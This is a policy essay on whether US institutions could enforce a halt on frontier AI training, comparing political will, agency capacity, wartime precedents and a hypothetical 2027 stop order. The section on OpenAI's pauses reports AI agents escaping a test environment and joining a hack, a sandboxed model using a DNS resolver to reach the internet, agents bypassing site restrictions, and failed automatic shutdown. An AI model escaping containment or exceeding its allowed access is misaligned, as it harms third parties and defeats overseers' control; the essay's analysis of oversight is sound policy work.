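*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments have often managed efforts on this scale when they had the will, and that the will to restrain AI could grow dramatically as the technology changes the world. The writer is still fairly pessimistic, though less so about domestic regulation than about international restraint. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects Congress to act in bursts. He told Transformer that perhaps nothing will happen until "some scary thing happens", and that there might then be great interest in strengthening CAISI.

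A weakness of this view is that political will depends partly on the institutions it is supposed to make unnecessary. The Institute for Progress notes that the government was largely unprepared for Mythos, despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching that level of hacking ability. A president who hears about a danger late will act late. If the first convincing evidence is a disaster, a halt will come only after the model that caused it has been built.

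### The case for capacity

MIRI wants a halt but does not think political will is enough to achieve one. It argues for building an "off switch" now, meaning the infrastructure to monitor frontier AI development and restrict it if necessary. It reasons that a halt may prove essential and the infrastructure could take years to build, so governments that wait for agreement on a halt will start too late. MIRI adds that people can support building the off switch without agreeing that anyone should use it.

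*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) strengthens this case by pointing out that the same mechanisms could restrict particular dangerous activities. Money spent on them would therefore not be wasted if a full halt never came.

The Institute for Progress reaches a similar conclusion, though it wants the government to be ready for new AI capabilities mainly for the sake of national security and competitiveness. It says that companies keep much of what they know secret and tend to give policymakers infrequent, sanitised briefings. Some important questions go unanswered because nobody in government has the resources to investigate them. Without better information, officials deciding which training runs to stop would have to rely heavily on the companies running them.

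These institutions would need legal authority as well as staff to enforce a halt. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, says the June 2026 executive order created the basic structure for a workable oversight system, but faults it for leaving participation voluntary.

Money is the easiest gap to fill. The Institute for Progress recommends raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million. It estimates that the Commerce Department can redirect roughly 70% of the $1.1 billion account that funds NIST's laboratories, and the $69 million increase would use about 9% of that flexible part. The department also has a fund for one-off needs, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could lend staff or pay CAISI to test models for them, though the institute thinks such stopgaps would not support even a minimal version of the centre.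 A commerce secretary who cared enough could therefore find the money within a year without waiting for Congress, but would still have to hire the people.

### How fast governments have built controls

Past emergencies provide some evidence for both sides. The table includes the two AI testing institutes and several controls that the US government set up in a hurry.

| What the government did | How long it took | What it had to start with |
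|---|---|---|
| Britain founded its AI institute | Six and a half months from the launch in November 2023 to the first published test results | A £100 million taskforce announced the previous April |
| The US founded its AI institute | Just over a year from the announcement in November 2023 to the first published test of a new model | NIST's standards experts |
| Ended civilian car production in 1942 | Nine weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor | Agencies that had begun restricting car output in 1941 |
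| Shared out steel, copper and aluminium by quantity in the Second World War | Eight months from announcing the plan to running it fully | An earlier priority system that worked badly |
| Restricted exports of masks and medical gloves in April 2020 | About a week | Customs officers at the ports |
| Took over airport security screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | One year from the law's passage | Existing checkpoints and private screeners |

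The American AI institute signed its first agreements for access to models, with Anthropic and OpenAI, ten months after the government announced the institute. Less than three months later, it published the results of its first test, on a new Anthropic model. Because getting access took longer than testing, a legal right to test models would probably have saved more time than a larger staff.

The wartime cases suggest that a government can forbid something much faster than it can ration it. To enforce the halt in car production, officials only had to check that factories had stopped making cars. To share out metals, they needed to know how much thousands of manufacturers required and how much the mills could produce. A ban on all training by five named companies would resemble the car order, while a ban on training above a limit would be more like the metals plan, because somebody would have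 to measure each run.

Car makers also had military orders to replace their lost business. AI developers could keep selling their existing models, but they would have no similar reason to welcome a halt.

On the morning of 11 September 2001, aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 were on the ground within roughly three hours. The halt relied almost entirely on existing capacity. Air traffic controllers already knew where the planes were, could speak to the pilots and had authority that pilots accepted. The government has no comparable system for tracking AI training runs.

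Officials who lack good information usually have to trust what people tell them. In 2020 the Small Business Administration began approving pandemic loans a week after Congress created the programme, relying largely on borrowers' own statements. Its inspector general later estimated that about $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent. A loan programme can still do some good despite a lot of fraud, but one secret training run could defeat the purpose of a halt.

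### Whether the staff and their allies would resist

CAISI, BIS and the NSA all have purposes that a halt would disrupt. CAISI is supposed to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The NSA wants the best models for its own work, and BIS now licenses chip sales that earn the government money. On this view, their staff would be slow to enforce a halt, and their allies in Congress and industry would stop supporting them.

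The problem with allies seems more serious than the problem with staff. A larger CAISI has support from both parties partly because its advocates promise it will help America compete. The Institute for Progress, for example, wants it to have enough people to "ensure American dominance in international AI standards". A member of Congress who voted for that might feel deceived if the centre's main job became stopping American companies from training models.

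Staff have usually followed changes of direction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the testing institute a new name and mission in June 2025, and its technical work continued. BIS had spent years controlling chips before the department used its powers to force a model offline. Some of CAISI's experts came from AI safety research and might welcome a halt. Those who opposed one would be more likely to resign, leak or work slowly than to refuse an order, though CAISI is too small to function well if many people left.

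The run-up to the car ban supports both sides. In 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, co-headed the war production agency. The agency accepted gradual cuts to car output while critics demanded much faster conversion to military work. After Pearl Harbor the government stopped car production altogether. An agency with close ties to industry delayed the ban but could not prevent it once the country was at war.

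A president who wanted a halt could probably overcome resistance inside the executive branch. But these institutions are unlikely to propose a halt themselves, and they might present the evidence in a way that makes one seem unnecessary.

### The danger of keeping the powers ready

Libertarian and free-market critics worry more about which AI company the government would choose to stop than about whether it could stop one. The R Street Institute argues that the June export-control order gave this president and later ones a tool they could use against "any lab, model, or company that becomes inconvenient". It describes Anthropic as a disfavoured firm and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no similar controls.

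Non-libertarians have raised this concern too. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the June 2026 executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Ordinary rulemaking lets people outside the government point out mistakes before a rule takes effect. In 2013 the United States and 40 other countries agreed to control exports of software used for hacking. The definitions were so vague that they also covered tools for legitimate security testing, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the agreement, then withdrew it after researchers and companies objected. The Anthropic letter was private, so nobody outside the government could comment on it before it took effect.

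The critics are right about the danger, but their evidence mostly counts against vague powers. The government did not design export controls to halt AI, and the lack of suitable rules is one reason officials could improvise freely in June. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons, a quick hearing and an expiry date. These safeguards would make favouritism easier to detect and challenge in court, and a halt imposed in good faith more likely to survive.

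They would not remove the danger entirely. To monitor training, officials would need to see companies' most valuable research, and a corrupt president could pass it to a favoured rival or threaten to. Anyone who thinks such abuse is more likely than an AI catastrophe has a reasonable argument for not building the monitoring system. But someone who thinks a halt will probably be necessary should worry more about what a president would improvise without that system.

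### OpenAI's pauses and its stop system

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its own training without a federal order. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hundreds of them took part in the hack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

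These precautions failed on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, a service that looks up website addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown did not work, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

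OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company abandoned training of the model that had escaped and planned a fresh run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. That same week, Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

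OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and says that output also stops if the system breaks down. The system covers all research work in which a model generates output, including a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The description does not cover pretraining, in which a model generates no output, though a company can stop pretraining in other ways.

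A federal order could make use of developers' own controls over their training runs. Once a developer decided to comply, it could end most of its frontier training almost immediately. No agency could stop the training that quickly from outside, except by cutting the power. Physically stopping the training would therefore depend more on the companies' own systems than on anything the government has.

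The companies' systems cannot supply the rest of what a halt needs. The 35 seconds begin when someone at OpenAI decides to stop a model, and the company can just as easily decide to restart it. OpenAI has also been slow to report incidents. According to TechSpot, Australian authorities learned in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics site in June. Outsiders sometimes find problems first. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded when Kahn wrote about it.

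OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces that Transluce, Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. These assessors could help verify a halt at OpenAI much sooner than new federal inspectors could. But they are there by agreement with the company, so the government would need to give them a legal right to stay and to report what they found.

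OpenAI also wants government help. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. A single developer can manage to stop for 11 days, but stopping for a year would be much harder while its rivals carried on. Agreeing to stop together also creates legal risks. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown had helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit by late September.

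### A president orders a stop

Suppose that in 2027, after a serious AI incident, the president orders developers in the United States to stop training any model beyond 10²⁶ operations, counting all stages of training together. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act but passed no new AI law, and there is no agreement with China. One leading developer has so far used 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a training run on a cluster equivalent to 300,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the run will pass the limit in just under four days.

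The table gives a judgement of what each body could do, assuming the president remains committed.

| Body or power | First day | First month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Gets the agencies to agree on one order | Settles disputes and deals with companies' chief executives | Coordinates, if the president still wants a halt |
| BIS, using the Defense Production Act | Sends orders to the known developers and largest cloud companies | Rules on borderline cases; asks courts to punish defiance | Runs a permanent office, if the order survives and Congress pays for it |
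| BIS, using export controls | Forbids developers to send partly trained models abroad | Tightens chip licences | Slows foreign rivals but cannot stop them |
| Compulsory reports under section 705 | Demands go to chip sellers and cloud companies | Sales records produce a partial list of large clusters | Regular reports cover most large clusters |
| CAISI | Supplies test results to justify the order | Advises on the limit and sends a few experts to the biggest sites | Revises the limit with a larger staff |
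| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Warn developers about attempts to steal model weights | Look for foreign projects that are speeding up | Track foreign projects; find some hidden ones |
| Developers' own controls | Stop the known runs within minutes or hours | Preserve logs that inspectors can check | Keep runs stopped only while the companies comply |

The first day of a halt could go surprisingly well. The homeland security secretary would sign the finding that the Defense Production Act requires, and BIS would send the orders. The leading developers would probably obey while their lawyers prepared to sue. The run using 300,000 chips would stop in time, because officials would know which company to contact.

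The order would first fall short on verification, probably within the first week. BIS could ask developers whether they had stopped, but it would have no reliable way to check. A less prominent company might have rented 50,000 H100s a few days before the order. At the same utilisation, it could start a run and reach 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. BIS would need about two months to produce even a first national count, so it might discover the cluster just as the run finished.

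Inspectors could shorten that time, but there are too few of them. If the United States has three quarters of the world's AI chips, it could have as many as 150 clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s. If CAISI sent out 20 staff in pairs, with each pair spending a week per cluster, they would need 15 weeks to visit them all once, and smaller clusters would have to wait. Staff from the Energy Department's laboratories could make this much faster, but they would need training and a legal right to enter.

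Weak verification alone would not end the halt, since most large companies would hesitate to commit a crime that hundreds of their employees could report. A court ruling is the first thing likely to end it. The timing could vary widely, as two pandemic orders suggest. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a 1944 public health law to stop many evictions. With extensions, the moratorium lasted almost a year before the Supreme Court ended it. In November 2021 the Labor Department required large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested. An appeals court suspended the rule the next day, another court revived it, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022.

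After an obvious disaster, a judge might leave the AI order in place for weeks or months. Without such a disaster, the companies would have a good chance of getting the order suspended in the first month. Either way, an open-ended ban based only on the Defense Production Act would probably not last a year.

Congress could save the order by passing a law that clearly authorised it. The main weakness would then be a lack of staff, because companies obeying the halt would gradually lose trust in it if officials could not check compliance. The limit would also need to come down as training became more efficient.

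Foreign competition would put growing pressure on the order. By the estimate in MIRI's draft agreement, the nearest Chinese developer would catch up after about six months. A president who had not reached an agreement with China by then would have trouble persuading Congress to continue it, even if BIS and CAISI were doing their jobs well.

In this scenario, political will determines whether the halt begins, and the institutions' capacity to enforce it strongly affects how long it lasts. Political will and capacity are hard to separate after the first few weeks, because a president loses support when an order appears to be failing.

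### If an institution disappeared

A halt depends heavily on an institution only if nothing else could do its job in time. By that standard, CAISI's experts matter more than the organisation itself. If CAISI closed, Britain's institute and private testers could supply evidence within weeks, but a new federal centre would have to win back staff who could earn much more in industry.

BIS would be harder to replace. Its licensing officers know the technology, its agents know the smuggling routes, and its lawyers know how to write orders that companies will follow. Another department could quickly issue a simple order to stop training, but rebuilding the system that controls chip exports would take much longer.

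Congress could replace the Defense Production Act quickly or not at all. President Harry Truman asked for emergency economic powers on 19 July 1950, less than a month after the Korean War began, and signed the Act seven weeks later. Congress might move as fast after an AI disaster. Without such an emergency, none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

The final column of the table distinguishes judgements from times that have a precedent.

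| Institution or power | What would replace it | How long that would take | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Britain's institute and private testers, then a new federal centre | Weeks for outside help; about a year for a new centre | Judgement for outside help; the first US institute's record for a new centre |
| NSA review of models | Energy Department laboratories working with CAISI | Six months to a year | Judgement |
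| BIS export controls | Treasury sanctions and customs checks, then a new licensing agency | Weeks for a crude ban; two years or more for full licensing | Judgement, though the 2020 mask order shows that a crude ban can be quick |
| BIS as manager of Defense Production Act orders | Another department, by presidential delegation | Weeks | Judgement |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | A new law | About two months in an emergency; perhaps never otherwise | The 1950 precedent for an emergency; judgement otherwise |
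| Reports under section 705 | Congressional subpoenas, voluntary answers and outside estimates | One to three months for a partial list | Judgement |
| Super Intelligence Force | The National Security Council | Days | Judgement |
| Developers' own stop systems (not federal) | Inspectors at each data centre, with power cuts as a last resort | Hours to cut power at a known site; a year or more to staff every large site | Judgement; the takeover of airport screening took a year with a law and ample money |
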